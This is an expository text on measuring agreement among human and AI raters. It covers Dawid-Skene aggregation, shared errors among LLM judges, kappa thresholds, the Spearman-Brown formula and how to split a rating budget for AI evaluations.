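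Majority voting can raise overall accuracy while lowering accuracy on difficult items. Suppose raters are right 90% of the time on four-fifths of the items and 30% of the time on the rest. A majority vote of five raters increases overall accuracy from 78% to 83%, but accuracy on the difficult fifth falls from 30% to 16%. If the difficult items all concern one dialect or one rare disease, voting leaves the people affected worse off. If difficult items made up more than about 40% of the total, voting would lower overall accuracy too.

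### The Dawid-Skene model

Majority voting also gives every rater's vote the same weight, whatever mistakes that rater tends to make. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each rater's error rates without an answer key. They applied the method to medical records, where several doctors may take the same patient's history and nobody knows the patient's "true" response.

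The model assumes that every item has one true label. It has two parts: how common each true label is, and an error table for each rater. For yes/no labels, the table contains the probability that the rater says "yes" when the truth is "yes" and the probability that they say "yes" when the truth is "no". The tables would be easy to fill in if the true labels were known, and the true labels would be easy to estimate if the tables were known. Since neither is known, the method alternates between them:

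1. Make a first guess at each item's true label, usually from the share of votes for each answer.
2. Use these guesses to estimate how common each label is and to fill in each rater's error table.
3. Use the tables to recalculate the probability of each true label for every item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives the formulas for the two repeated steps. For step 2, suppose the probabilities of being truly "yes" add up to 200 across all items, and to 150 across the items Rater A labelled "yes". Step 2 then estimates that Rater A says "yes" to 150/200, or 75%, of the true "yes" items.

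Passonneau and Carpenter give an example of step 3. Suppose 20% of items are truly "yes" and three raters have these error tables:

| | Says "yes" when the truth is "yes" | Says "yes" when the truth is "no" | Label for this item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 75% | 40% | Yes |
| Rater B | 65% | 30% | Yes |
| Rater C | 90% | 20% | No |

For each possible truth, multiply how common it is by the probability of each rater's label:

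truth is "yes": 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975

truth is "no": 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768

The probability that the true answer is "yes" is 0.00975 / (0.00975 + 0.0768), or 11%, although two of the three raters said "yes". It is this low because true "yes" items are rare, A and B often say "yes" by mistake, and C seldom misses a true "yes".

A rater who says "no" to everything does not affect the result, because that label multiplies the likelihoods of both possible answers by 1. A rater who is always wrong is as useful as one who is always right if the error table is correct.

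It may seem odd that agreement can reveal accuracy at all. In a simple case, each rater is equally accurate on "yes" and "no" items, and all mistakes are independent. If two raters' accuracies are *p*₁ and *p*₂, then

2 × agreement − 1 = (2*p*₁ − 1)(2*p*₂ − 1)

Three raters give three such equations, enough to solve for three accuracies. For example, if A and B agree on 74% of items, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%, the left-hand sides are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two values that involve A (0.48 and 0.32) and dividing by the third gives 0.64, which is (2*p*₁ − 1)², so A's accuracy is 90%. The same steps give 80% for B and 70% for C.

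Dawid-Skene can clearly outperform majority voting when its assumptions fit the data. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated twelve annotators, two of them adversarial, who labelled 1,500 items. When annotators missed true "yes" items more often than they wrongly answered "yes", and each item had three labels, Dawid-Skene recovered 88.1% of the true labels and majority voting recovered 79.4%. Weighting annotators by reliability did no better than voting, because a single weight per person can't represent two different error rates. In a separate comparison without the adversarial annotators, Dawid-Skene's advantage was only 3.0 to 3.5 points.

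### What happens when raters share a mistake

The Dawid-Skene model assumes that raters are independent given the true label. Once you know an item's true label, learning that one rater got it wrong should not change the probability that another did. This assumption fails when raters tend to get the same items wrong.

Suppose A is right 90% of the time, while B and C are right 70% of the time and always make the same mistakes. B and C agree on every item, and each agrees with A on 66% of items. The calculation above gives an estimated accuracy of 100% for B and C and 66% for A, so it ranks the most accurate rater last.

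*Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) explains that, for human coders, the assumption requires errors to be unrelated to the content of the text. This is hard to satisfy because, for example, a sarcastic speech about immigration is likely to mislead several of the coders judging its tone.

AI models may share training data, designs and instructions, which can lead them to make the same mistakes. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) gives an example with three AI judges, two of which tend to vote together. For one combination of votes, a method that assumes the judges' errors are independent gives the wrong label a probability of 96.8%, despite using each judge's correct error rates. The true probability is 3.8%, because this combination is 25 times as likely under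 the other label. The numbers are deliberately extreme, but they show that combining votes correctly can require more than accurate error rates for each judge.

They also tested six real AI judges on three tasks. Their method estimates which judges tend to vote together, still without using the correct labels:

| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote, assuming independence | Allowing for dependence |
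|---|---|---|---|
| Does a passage answer a question? | 80% | 82% | 90% |
| Is a comment toxic? | 69% | 72% | 79% |
| Is a summary accurate? | 60% | 61% | 68% |

For toxicity, the "correct" label was decided by a vote among human annotators, so the gain there is closer agreement with people's opinions. Balasubramanian and colleagues also prove that, in some situations, a method that assumes judges are independent keeps making errors no matter how many judges are added, even if each judge is better than chance.

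Modelling dependence between raters works when only some of them share a mistake, or when shared mistakes produce an unusual pattern of votes. If every rater confidently makes the same mistake on the same items, their labels look exactly like correct ones, so no calculation on the labels alone can find the error.

The assumption of one true label can also fail. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) applied Dawid-Skene to safety ratings from people who often disagreed. The model treated legitimate minority views as incompetence and pushed its estimates toward "unsafe". When more than one reading is defensible, a more certain estimate isn't necessarily better.

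### What a few known answers add

Even when the assumptions hold, labels alone can't show whether the raters are mostly right or mostly wrong. In the example of three raters with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%, accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% fit the data equally well, because every pair would agree just as often. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) describes this problem and notes that resolving it requires outside information, such as knowing that a particular annotator is better than chance. A few items with known answers would be enough.

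If a dataset contained only items on which each rater is right 30% of the time, the Dawid-Skene model would probably estimate the raters' accuracy at 70% and give nearly every item the wrong label.

Known answers become more important when there are few raters. Two raters giving yes/no labels produce four counts, which provide only three independent proportions, but the model has five unknowns: the share of true "yes" items and two error rates per rater. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used Dawid-Skene with only two AI classifiers and took its starting values from 400 human labels. *VGGSounder* (2025), a test set of labelled videos, kept the labels of a trusted subset fixed throughout the calculation and used annotators' mistakes on that subset to set the starting values of their error tables.

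Once a rater's error rates are known, correcting an overall count doesn't require independence. Suppose a rater says "yes" to 90% of true "yes" items and 10% of true "no" items, and labels 26% of a dataset "yes". If *m* is the true share of "yes" items, then

0.26 = 0.9*m* + 0.1(1 − *m*)

so *m* is 20%. The equation involves only one rater, so it doesn't matter whether others make the same mistakes. It corrects the total without showing which labels are wrong, and it fails if the rater's error rates differ between the items with known answers and the rest.

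Those items should therefore be a random sample of the real work. Attention checks are unsuitable because researchers choose items that everyone should get right. A small sample also leaves a lot of uncertainty. A rater who gets 80 out of 100 items right could have a true accuracy from about 71% to 87%. If 100 random items reveal no shared mistakes, such mistakes could still affect about 3% of the dataset.

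The reference answers also have to come from a more reliable source than the raters. The trusted subset in *VGGSounder* consists of items with five independent annotations each, but five people can share a misunderstanding. Stronger evidence would be the course of a patient's disease after a biopsy, or a fingerprint whose source the researchers recorded. No such evidence exists for a question such as how long a sentence should be.

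### AI suggestions can make raters converge

Raters can also pick up shared mistakes while they work. Suppose two annotators are each right on 80% of yes/no items and make their errors independently, so they agree on 68% of items. They then see suggestions from an AI model that is also right 80% of the time, and each accepts them on a random half of the items. Their accuracy stays at 80%, but their agreement rises to 76% because they both accept the same suggestion on a quarter of the items.

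In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested how suggested labels affect annotators, using 410 people and more than 7,000 annotations. The annotators read excerpts from community conversations in New York, mostly about health and vaccination, and chose which themes applied. Some worked alone. Others saw labels suggested by GPT-4, presented as a plain list, as a list that disclosed its source, or as highlighted options. Five people labelled each of 200 excerpts in every condition, and the researchers repeated part of the experiment with another AI model and with conversations from Boston.

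Annotators readily accepted the suggestions, and the mix of labels changed significantly. They generally reported understanding the task better, but they didn't work faster. In New York they spent 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions and 66 to 91 seconds with them, though they may have spent some of the extra time answering a question about the suggestions. About 12% of the answers to comprehension checks were wrong, with no significant difference between conditions.

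When the researchers evaluated the models against the labels people chose with AI help, the models' measured performance rose significantly. The comparison is partly circular, because the model's suggestions had influenced those labels. The new labels weren't necessarily worse, since the task was subjective and annotators found the suggestions helpful. But a team that saw only the higher score could easily attribute it to the model's accuracy rather than its influence on the annotators.

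*Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* reports an experiment in which 18 annotators each labelled ten videos, five with AI suggestions and five without, giving six sets of labels for each of 30 videos. With suggestions, agreement between annotators rose from 0.62 to 0.67 on a chance-corrected scale, while agreement with the consensus of all six hardly changed, from 0.63 to 0.64. The consensus included the annotation being compared with it and isn't necessarily correct, so agreement with it doesn't measure whether judgment improved.

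The annotators seem to have converged mostly on timing. The spread in where they marked the end of an event fell by 42%, and the spread in where they marked the start fell by 27%. The variety of labels for the events barely changed, and annotators left only 24% of the suggestions unedited. They seem to have marked boundaries more consistently rather than lost their different interpretations, but the study is too small to rule out a subtler influence.

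### AI judges that repeat themselves

Developers now often use language models as judges to compare the answers of other models. These judges can be very consistent. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges from nine providers in 118 runs, with about 541,000 judgments. For 16 of the judges, they repeated each comparison three to five times and swapped the order of the two answers. On a score where 1 means identical verdicts every time, these 16 averaged 0.943 on MT-Bench, a set of comparisons based on human preferences, and 0.911 on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct.

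Norman and colleagues measured how often a judge chose the answer in a given position and defined position bias as the distance between that rate and 50%. Because every pair appeared in both orders, an unbiased judge should choose each position equally often.

| Judge | Consistency on MT-Bench | Position bias on MT-Bench | Kappa with correct answers on JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 | 0.289 |
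| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 | 0.578 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 0.038 | 0.841 |

A bias of 0.192 means that Qwen 3 8B favored one position by roughly 69% to 31%. A judge can be both highly consistent and strongly biased, since one that always chose the first answer would be perfectly consistent, though Norman and colleagues call this combination a paradox. Only two of the 16 judges had both a consistency above 0.95 and a bias above 0.10. Three judges in the table have almost the same consistency but differ greatly in how often they are right.

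A judge's consistency also depends on its "temperature", a setting that controls the randomness of a model's output. Norman and colleagues ran every judge at a temperature of 0, which minimizes that randomness. In earlier research they cite, judges gave the same verdict more than 95% of the time at 0, but as little as 70% of the time at 1. Lowering the temperature makes a judge more repeatable without giving it new information. Norman and colleagues also switched off the models' built-in reasoning, so their results may not apply to judges that reason before answering.

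They also found that on MT-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the human verdict 85% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.51. They attribute gaps like this to chance agreement, but that doesn't seem to explain the whole gap. If the three verdicts (first answer, second answer or tie) were equally common, chance agreement would be a third, and 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.77. Their percentages leave out items that people called ties, which probably explains much of the remaining gap.

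Swapping the order of the answers reveals position bias without an answer key, because the right verdict can't depend on the order. Researchers can test in the same way for any other irrelevant influence they think of, but a judge that always preferred the more confident answer would pass the swap test. Matching human labels doesn't prove that a judge is assessing the right quality either. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) describes judges that were built to be blind to the quality in question and still reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets. If those labels were choices between two options, guessing would have reproduced about half of them.

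AI models were also more consistent than the expert who labelled the Sumerian myths. Shvets had three models each label the myths ten times, and their kappas with their own earlier labels ranged from 0.50 to 0.85, compared with 0.17 to 0.29 for the expert. The comparison is uneven because the models' runs were almost simultaneous, while the expert's were months apart. The models, especially Claude Opus, also tended to use a similar order of story functions across myths, while the expert's orders had little in common. Shvets warns that "stable structure is not evidence of understanding". A reader who fitted every myth to the same template would label each myth much the same way every time, even if the template suited none of them.

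## How much agreement is enough and how many ratings to collect

Judgments can agree and still be wrong, but low agreement limits how far anyone can rely on them. Researchers therefore have to decide how much agreement their purpose requires and how many ratings they need to reach it.

### Where the cut-offs come from

Many researchers look up their coefficient on a scale that the statisticians J. Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977:

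| Kappa | Strength of agreement |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor |
| 0–0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21–0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41–0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61–0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81–1.00 | Almost perfect |

Landis and Koch called these divisions arbitrary. They wanted consistent words for discussing one example, in which two neurologists judged how likely patients were to have multiple sclerosis.

Klaus Krippendorff, who developed alpha, suggested relying on data with an alpha of at least 0.80, drawing only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.80, and discarding anything lower. These cutoffs began as a working policy in a 1969 study of television violence that he co-wrote. An alpha of 0.80 means that raters disagree a fifth as much as they would by chance, and 0.667 means a third as much. The cutoffs don't follow from the mathematics. Krippendorff was strict because of the consequences of a wrong conclusion,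 and he advised setting a higher minimum when those consequences would be serious.

A coefficient of 0.65 counts as "substantial" on one of the two scales and as grounds for discarding the data on the other. Conventions also vary by field and by coefficient. According to James, psychologists and medical researchers often treat an intraclass correlation above 0.75 as strong.

A fixed cut-off also doesn't account for the choice of items. In the earlier example of two raters who each mislabel 10% of items, kappa was 0.64 when half the items were truly "yes" and 0.39 when a tenth were. On Landis and Koch's scale, the same two raters' agreement would be "substantial" in the first case and "fair" in the second.

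In *Cross-replication Reliability*, Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021) argue that the scale suited an older way of working, in which two graduate students followed detailed guidelines to rate a balanced set of items. Journals typically expect a coefficient of at least 0.6, but crowdworkers judging whether online comments are toxic usually reach only 0.2 to 0.4. Wong and colleagues think the rigid standard has led researchers to stop reporting agreement. The creators of ImageNet, a widely used set of labelled images, never reported agreement.

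*Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2024) found that publications introducing text datasets often report an agreement coefficient without explaining what it means for their data. It also found that many samples were too small to support sound conclusions about agreement.

### What the ratings are for

*Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* suggests a better standard, which is to judge agreement by how the assessment will be used. In the earlier balanced set of 100 items, two raters agreed on 80 and kappa was 0.60. If "yes" means that a patient needs surgery, that result is alarming, because a fifth of the patients would get different advice from the other doctor. If the raters are only estimating how many of the 100 items are "yes", their disagreements over particular items cancel out and both arrive at 50.

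So instead of asking whether 0.60 is good, researchers can ask how much the decision would change with different raters or items:

| Use of the ratings | Question to ask |
|---|---|
| One rater decides each case | How often would another rater decide differently? |
| An average or vote becomes the item's score | How closely would a new panel reproduce it? |
| The ratings estimate an overall rate or average | How far would the estimate move with new items and new raters? |
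| The ratings compare two AI models | How likely is the study to detect a difference that matters? |

Someone still has to set a limit. As in a noise audit, it's easier to do so fairly before seeing the results.

### Uncertainty from the choice of items

A coefficient from a sample of items is only an estimate of what the raters would achieve on all such items. For kappa, the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) is roughly

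standard error ≈ √(observed agreement × (1 − observed agreement) / number of items) / (1 − expected agreement)

With 100 items, 80% observed agreement and 50% expected agreement, kappa is 0.60 and its standard error is √(0.80 × 0.20 / 100) / 0.50 = 0.08. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from about 0.44 to 0.76. That range spans "moderate" to "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale. By Krippendorff's cutoffs, it includes values at which the data should be discarded and values good enough for tentative conclusions.

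Adding items narrows the interval slowly, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of items. With 400 items the interval would be 0.52 to 0.68, and narrowing it to 0.05 either side of the estimate would take nearly 1,000.

Kappa estimates are less precise when the categories are skewed. In the skewed set, where the raters also agreed on 80 of 100 items, kappa was 0.22. A fuller formula, which allows for uncertainty in the expected agreement, gives an interval of about −0.03 to 0.46, so 100 items are too few to tell whether the raters agreed more often than they would by chance.

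### New raters as well as new items

These intervals describe how much the same two raters would agree on new items. They don't account for the possibility that two other raters would agree much more or much less.

Wong and colleagues show how large that difference can be, using four million judgments of facial expressions in videos made by rater pools in Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur and Budapest. All three pools used the same videos, platform and rating form. For "love", kappa was similar in all three cities, between 0.54 and 0.67. For "contemplation", it was 0.05 in Mexico City, 0.12 in Budapest and 0.75 in Kuala Lumpur. Researchers could not have predicted the low agreement in the other two cities from an interval based only on the Kuala Lumpur raters.

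Even when two pools have similar kappas, their raters may not agree with each other. To test this, Wong and colleagues compute a "cross-kappa", which compares each label from one pool only with labels from the other:

| Label | Pools | Kappa within each pool | Cross-kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.51, 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Contentment | Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur | 0.45, 0.64 | −0.03 |
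| Awe | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.12, 0.12 | 0.08 |

Raters in Mexico City and Budapest agreed about sadness almost as well across the two cities as within them. For contentment, raters agreed within Mexico City and within Kuala Lumpur, but agreement between the two cities was no better than chance. The two groups of raters seem to have had different ideas of what contentment looks like.

The cross-kappa for awe, in contrast, was low because people hardly agreed about awe even within the same city, so little agreement could be expected between cities. Dividing the cross-kappa by the square root of the product of the two within-city kappas, as in the correction for attenuation, gives 0.69. This suggests that the two cities' average ratings were probably fairly similar, even though individual ratings were erratic.

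Wong and colleagues propose comparing the crowd's agreement with that of trusted raters, such as medical experts, instead of using a fixed cut-off. A team can have the experts label a random part of the dataset at least twice, then compare agreement among the crowd, among the experts, and between the two groups. If the crowd agrees much more than the experts do, its members may be colluding or following oversimplified instructions. If it agrees much less, the instructions may be unclear, the crowd may be underqualified, or its members may just be more diverse.

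Most teams can't hire a second pool of raters, but they can estimate how much their result depends on the particular people they hired. The usual method is the bootstrap, which uses the study's own data to imitate repeating the study. For a study of 100 items, a computer draws 100 items at random, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It then recalculates the agreement coefficient, and repeats both steps a thousand times or more. The middle 95% of the results form the 95% confidence interval.

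For the interval to apply to new raters, the computer has to draw raters the same way it draws items. If it draws the same rater twice, it shouldn't compare the two copies, because they agree perfectly. The method also needs a reasonable number of raters, because two raters give only one pair to compare and no information about how a third would differ.

### The reliability of an average

When researchers use the average of several ratings, the reliability of a single rating understates how dependable their data are. The Spearman-Brown formula, which dates from 1910, converts one into the other. If *r* is the reliability of one rating, the reliability of the average of *n* raters is

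*nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

If a single rater's scores have a reliability of 0.40, 40% of their variance comes from differences among the items and 60% is noise. Averaging five raters divides the noise variance by five, from 60 to 12, while the item variance stays at 40. The reliability of the average is then 40 / (40 + 12) = 0.77.

| Raters averaged | Reliability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.57 |
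| 3 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.87 |
| 20 | 0.93 |

The first few raters help most. When Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst simulated people drawing boxes on images, the gains from adding raters were clearly smaller beyond about six to eight.

Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, tested the formula on a well-known dataset of 353 word pairs. Thirteen people had rated how similar the words in each pair were, and researchers use only the averages. Wong and Paritosh collected two new sets of 13 ratings per pair. Reliability between the two sets was 0.574 for single ratings but 0.940 for averages of 13. The formula came close to the measured values even when they gave it only two ratings per pair.

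They recommend reporting both figures, because the lower one describes the labelling process and the higher one describes the data that people use. They know of no equivalent formula for majority votes on yes/no labels. A team with enough raters can split them at random into two panels, take each panel's majority vote and calculate kappa between the votes. The result measures the reliability of a panel half the size of the full group.

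A team can also rearrange the formula to plan a study. To reach a reliability *R*, it needs *R*(1 − *r*) / (*r*(1 − *R*)) raters per item, where *r* is the reliability of a single rater. If *r* is 0.40, the team needs six raters to reach 0.80 and 14 to reach 0.90. But *r* is uncertain. If it comes from a pilot study with two ratings of each of 100 items, the 95% interval around 0.40 is about 0.22 to 0.55. Reaching 0.80 would take 15 raters if *r* were 0.22 and four if it were 0.55.

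*Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) compared two human readers, a non-expert and a professional annotation team, and found a kappa of 0.17. Two frontier AI models agreed with each other much more, with a kappa of 0.60. The paper concludes that the low human agreement leaves no dependable human reference against which to test an AI judge. Averaging several ratings can sometimes make a task usable even when individual raters agree poorly.

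The conclusion is right for a single human reader. But if 0.17 were the reliability of one rating on a numerical scale, the average of about 20 similar raters would reach 0.80. Collecting that many ratings would make sense if raters' impressions simply varied. If they disagreed because the categories were unclear, fixing the categories would take less work. The paper recommends doing this with fewer labels and criteria that readers can check, and measuring human agreement before anyone tests an AI judge.

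The Spearman-Brown formula assumes that raters are interchangeable and that their noise is independent. Averaging 20 raters' scores doesn't remove a mistake they all share. The average can also match nobody's opinion, as when half the raters find a joke harmless and the other half find it deeply offensive.

### More raters or more repeats

Asking one person five times is not the same as asking five people once. If *L*, *P* and *O* are the variances of level noise, stable pattern noise and occasion noise, the noise left in an item's average score is

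*n* raters, once each: (*L* + *P* + *O*) / *n*

one rater, *m* times: *L* + *P* + *O* / *m*

Repeated ratings by the same person don't reduce the first two terms, because a severe judge is still severe on the fifth attempt. For the same number of ratings, using different raters is therefore never worse and usually much better.

Adding a second rater reduces noise more than unlimited repeat ratings by the first whenever level noise and stable pattern noise together exceed occasion noise. In the 1981 sentencing study, the total noise variance was 18.5, a standard deviation of 4.3 years, and occasion noise contributed at most about 6.7 of that variance (leaving aside moods that lasted a whole interview). Averaging any number of fresh sentences by one judge for the same offender would therefore leave a variance of at least 11.8, a standard deviation of 3.4 years. Averaging one sentence from each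 of two judges would reduce the standard deviation to 3.0 years.

Researchers still need some repeat ratings from the same person to measure occasion noise. Repeats are also the right choice for learning what one particular person thinks. For example, a film service that wants to know a customer's taste gains little from asking someone else.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose a team can pay for 1,200 ratings of a chatbot's answers on a ten-point scale. It has 60 raters, who give 20 ratings each. The answers differ in quality with a variance of 4, and each of the three kinds of noise has a variance of 1. The team could rate as many answers as possible, get several raters for each answer, or have one rater score each answer several times:

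| Plan | Answers rated | Standard error of the chatbot's average | Noise in one answer's score | Reliability of one answer's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rater per answer, once | 1,200 | 0.15 points | 1.7 points | 0.57 |
| Five raters per answer, once each | 240 | 0.19 points | 0.8 points | 0.87 |
| One rater per answer, five times | 240 | 0.20 points | 1.5 points | 0.65 |

Each standard error is the square root of a sum of four terms: the variance among answers divided by the number of answers, the variance from level noise divided by the number of raters, the variance from stable pattern noise divided by the number of rater-answer pairs, and the variance from occasion noise divided by the number of ratings. For the first plan, the sum is 4/1,200 + 1/60 + 1/1,200 + 1/1,200 = 0.0217, and its square root is 0.15.

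If the team only wants the chatbot's average score, it should collect ratings of 1,200 different answers. If it wants to know which answers are good, perhaps to find the worst and fix them, it should have five raters score each answer. For either purpose, having one rater score an answer five times is worse than having five raters score it once. But the team could use 100 of its ratings for disguised repeats spread over many raters, which is enough to estimate the variance of occasion noise to within about 28%.

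More than three-quarters of the uncertainty in the first plan comes from the 1/60 term, which reflects which raters the team happened to hire. Doubling the number of ratings to 2,400 with the same 60 people would only reduce the standard error from 0.15 to 0.14, while spreading the original 1,200 ratings over 120 people would reduce it to 0.12.

If the same raters score two chatbots, their general severity affects both averages equally and cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. But their lasting preferences for one chatbot's style still affect the difference, so a comparison also needs many raters.

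### How many ratings an AI evaluation needs

Developers commonly collect one to five ratings per item when they compare AI models with human judgments. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), Homan, Korn and colleagues simulated such comparisons using one model whose answers followed the same pattern as people's and another that was slightly worse. They then checked how much data a statistical test needed to tell the two models apart. Even five to ten responses per item were often too few. With 1,000 items, a test based on the average size of the models' errors needed at least 25 raters per item, or 25,000 ratings.

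Later simulations in *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) gave more encouraging figures. They covered budgets from 100 to 50,000 ratings and up to 500 raters per item, using patterns of answers from real datasets. The table shows the smallest budget tested that was enough to detect a difference between the models, and the number of raters per item that worked best at that budget. "Accuracy" compares the model's most common answer with the most common human answer. "Total variation" compares the full spread of answers, such as 60% "toxic" and 40% "not toxic".

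| Dataset | Accuracy | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 ratings, 1 per item | 1,000 ratings, 120 per item |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 ratings, 1 per item | 500 ratings, 80 per item |
| Offensive text, rated in 21 countries | 2,500 ratings, 2 per item | 1,000 ratings, 140 per item |

The best balance between the number of items and the number of ratings per item depends on the measure. With many responses per item, even the worse of two models usually has the same most common answer as the human raters, so accuracy can't distinguish the models. Total variation, however, needs many raters per item because two or three people can't show whether opinion is split 60–40 or 90–10.

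In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) turn these results into advice for developers. They say that one, three or five raters per item are often not enough, that reliable results often take more than ten, and that about 1,000 ratings can be enough if the team divides them well. The figure of more than ten raters applies to measures of the range of opinion. For accuracy, they recommend adding items rather than raters.

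The figure of 1,000 ratings needs caution because it applies to a fairly large difference between the models, and smaller differences take far more data. At 120 ratings per item, it also covers only eight comments. In the simulation, a handful of items can reveal the problem because the worse model is equally degraded on every item, but a real model may fail only on sarcasm or on one dialect. If such comments make up a tenth of the total, eight random comments have a 43% chance of including none. A team should therefore choose enough items to cover the kinds of case it cares about before spending the rest of its budget on more raters. Pandita and colleagues also say they have not tested their recommendations by collecting new data.

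These simulations treated every rating as if it came from a different person. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) dropped that assumption in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. They used a dataset in which the same 123 people had judged the safety of 350 chatbot conversations, and resampled the people as well as the conversations. When they randomly altered 20% of the worse model's answers, an analysis that ignored who gave each rating could detect the difference in accuracy between the two models with 25,000 ratings. Resampling the raters too added so much uncertainty that even 50,000 ratings were not enough.

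Measures based on the full spread of answers did better. The budget for one of them, the average error in the shares of people choosing each answer, rose from 1,000 to 2,500 ratings, with 100 raters per conversation. In a dataset where the same small group had labelled each batch of 20 comments, allowing for the batches raised the budget for accuracy from 500 to 2,500 ratings, even with a larger difference between the models.

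The exact number of ratings needed is uncertain because the largest simulated studies reused the same 123 people and 350 conversations many times. But any team can record an anonymous identifier for each rater. Without one, nobody can later check how much a result depended on who did the rating.

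## Acting on the results in annotation and in institutions

Once a study has shown where inconsistency comes from, an organization can choose a remedy that fits the cause. Longer breaks can help a tired judge when a stricter rulebook won't, but they won't make a severe judge lenient. Every remedy can also remove differences worth keeping.

### Matching the remedy to the source

| Source | Remedies | What they can suppress |
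|---|---|---|
| Level noise | Training on shared examples; adjusting for each rater's average; comparisons instead of scores | A group's well-founded tendency to see more harm, or more merit |
| Stable pattern noise | Clearer rules; open discussion of criteria | Defensible readings, and attention to facts the rules leave out |
| Occasion noise | Shorter sessions; averaging repeat ratings; formulas | Learning, and good reasons for changing one's mind |

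Subtracting each annotator's average from their scores can remove much of the level noise. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), for example, annotators' average scores for aesthetic quality ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a five-point scale. The adjustment is safe only if everyone scored the same items or random samples of them. It can also erase a real difference of view. If people who are often the target of an insult rate more comments as offensive than others do, the adjustment removes that difference as if they were just harsher raters.

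Comparisons avoid the problem in another way, because a strict rater and a generous one can still agree about which of two items is better. In the same study, the correlation between an annotator's ranking and the group's ranged from 0.78 to 0.92 with comparisons and from 0.71 to 0.87 with scores. But a comparison can't show that both items are bad.

Training raters together is the usual alternative, but their agreement still needs to be measured afterwards. For *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, Pastor and Oostdijk (2026) had five annotators look for enthymemes, which are arguments that leave a premise or conclusion unstated. The writer of one tweet, for example, rejects the COVID vaccine because they want to have babies, without stating the premise that the vaccine causes infertility. An expert gave the annotators feedback on a practice batch before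 the main work began. Krippendorff's alpha still ranged from 0.22 to 0.75 across batches, depending mostly on which annotators worked on each.

Clearer rules can reduce stable pattern noise when raters differ because the instructions left something open. They can also raise agreement without making the labels more accurate. A rule that a comment is offensive if and only if it contains a swear word would bring agreement close to 100%, but it would mislabel friendly banter and miss politely worded cruelty. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites earlier work in which paraphrasing the guidelines lowered agreement from a kappa of 0.81 to 0.72, although the annotators confirmed that the task was the same. A team that rewrites its rules should therefore test the new version on a small sample before relabelling everything.

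Tired raters need less work per day. Most of Pastor and Oostdijk's annotators found more than two hours a day excruciating and reported that the quality of their work fell after that. Averaging a rater's repeated judgments also reduces occasion noise, but if the rater has learned something between judgments, the average mixes a better judgment with a worse one. A formula fitted to a rater's past judgments goes further by giving identical cases identical answers, but it also discards whatever sound judgment it failed to capture.

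Asking people to confirm their recorded answers is a poor substitute for asking the questions again. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) had 50 people choose between AI-written texts, then secretly swapped four of each person's choices. Thirty-nine people detected none of the swaps, so someone who clicked the wrong button might well approve the mistake on review.

Harvey and colleagues classify annotation problems by cause, drawing on their interviews and a review of 132 publications:

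| Cause | What is wrong | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The annotator didn't follow the instructions | Retrain, give feedback or remove annotators |
| Ambiguity | The instructions don't settle the answer | Improve the instructions or categories |
| Impossibility | The item doesn't contain enough information | Reprocess or remove the item |
| Subjectivity | The answer depends on the annotator's values or beliefs | Improve the instructions or categories |
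| Identity | The wrong kind of annotator did the work | Remove those annotators |

An example of the last problem is using AI-generated labels for a task meant to record human preferences. The classification matters because low agreement looks much the same whatever caused it. Harvey and colleagues cite research in which managers treated all low-agreement labels as mistakes and refused to pay large numbers of annotators. That was unfair to the workers, and it couldn't have fixed unclear instructions or unanswerable items. Harvey and colleagues' remedy for subjectivity is better instructions, which can tell annotators whose point of view to take but can't show that it's the right one.

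### What slips do to test sets

Developers test AI models by comparing the models' answers with human labels. Suppose the labels are yes/no and the raters slip 15% of the time, as in the hate speech study. A model that always gives the label the raters would settle on will match only the 85% of recorded labels that aren't slips. An imperfect model also gains some undeserved credit, because a wrong answer matches the label whenever the rater slipped. If the model's true accuracy is *A*, then

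measured accuracy = 0.85*A* + 0.15(1 − *A*) = 0.15 + 0.7*A*

| True accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100% | 85% |
| 95% | 81.5% |
| 90% | 78% |
| 80% | 71% |
| 50% | 50% |
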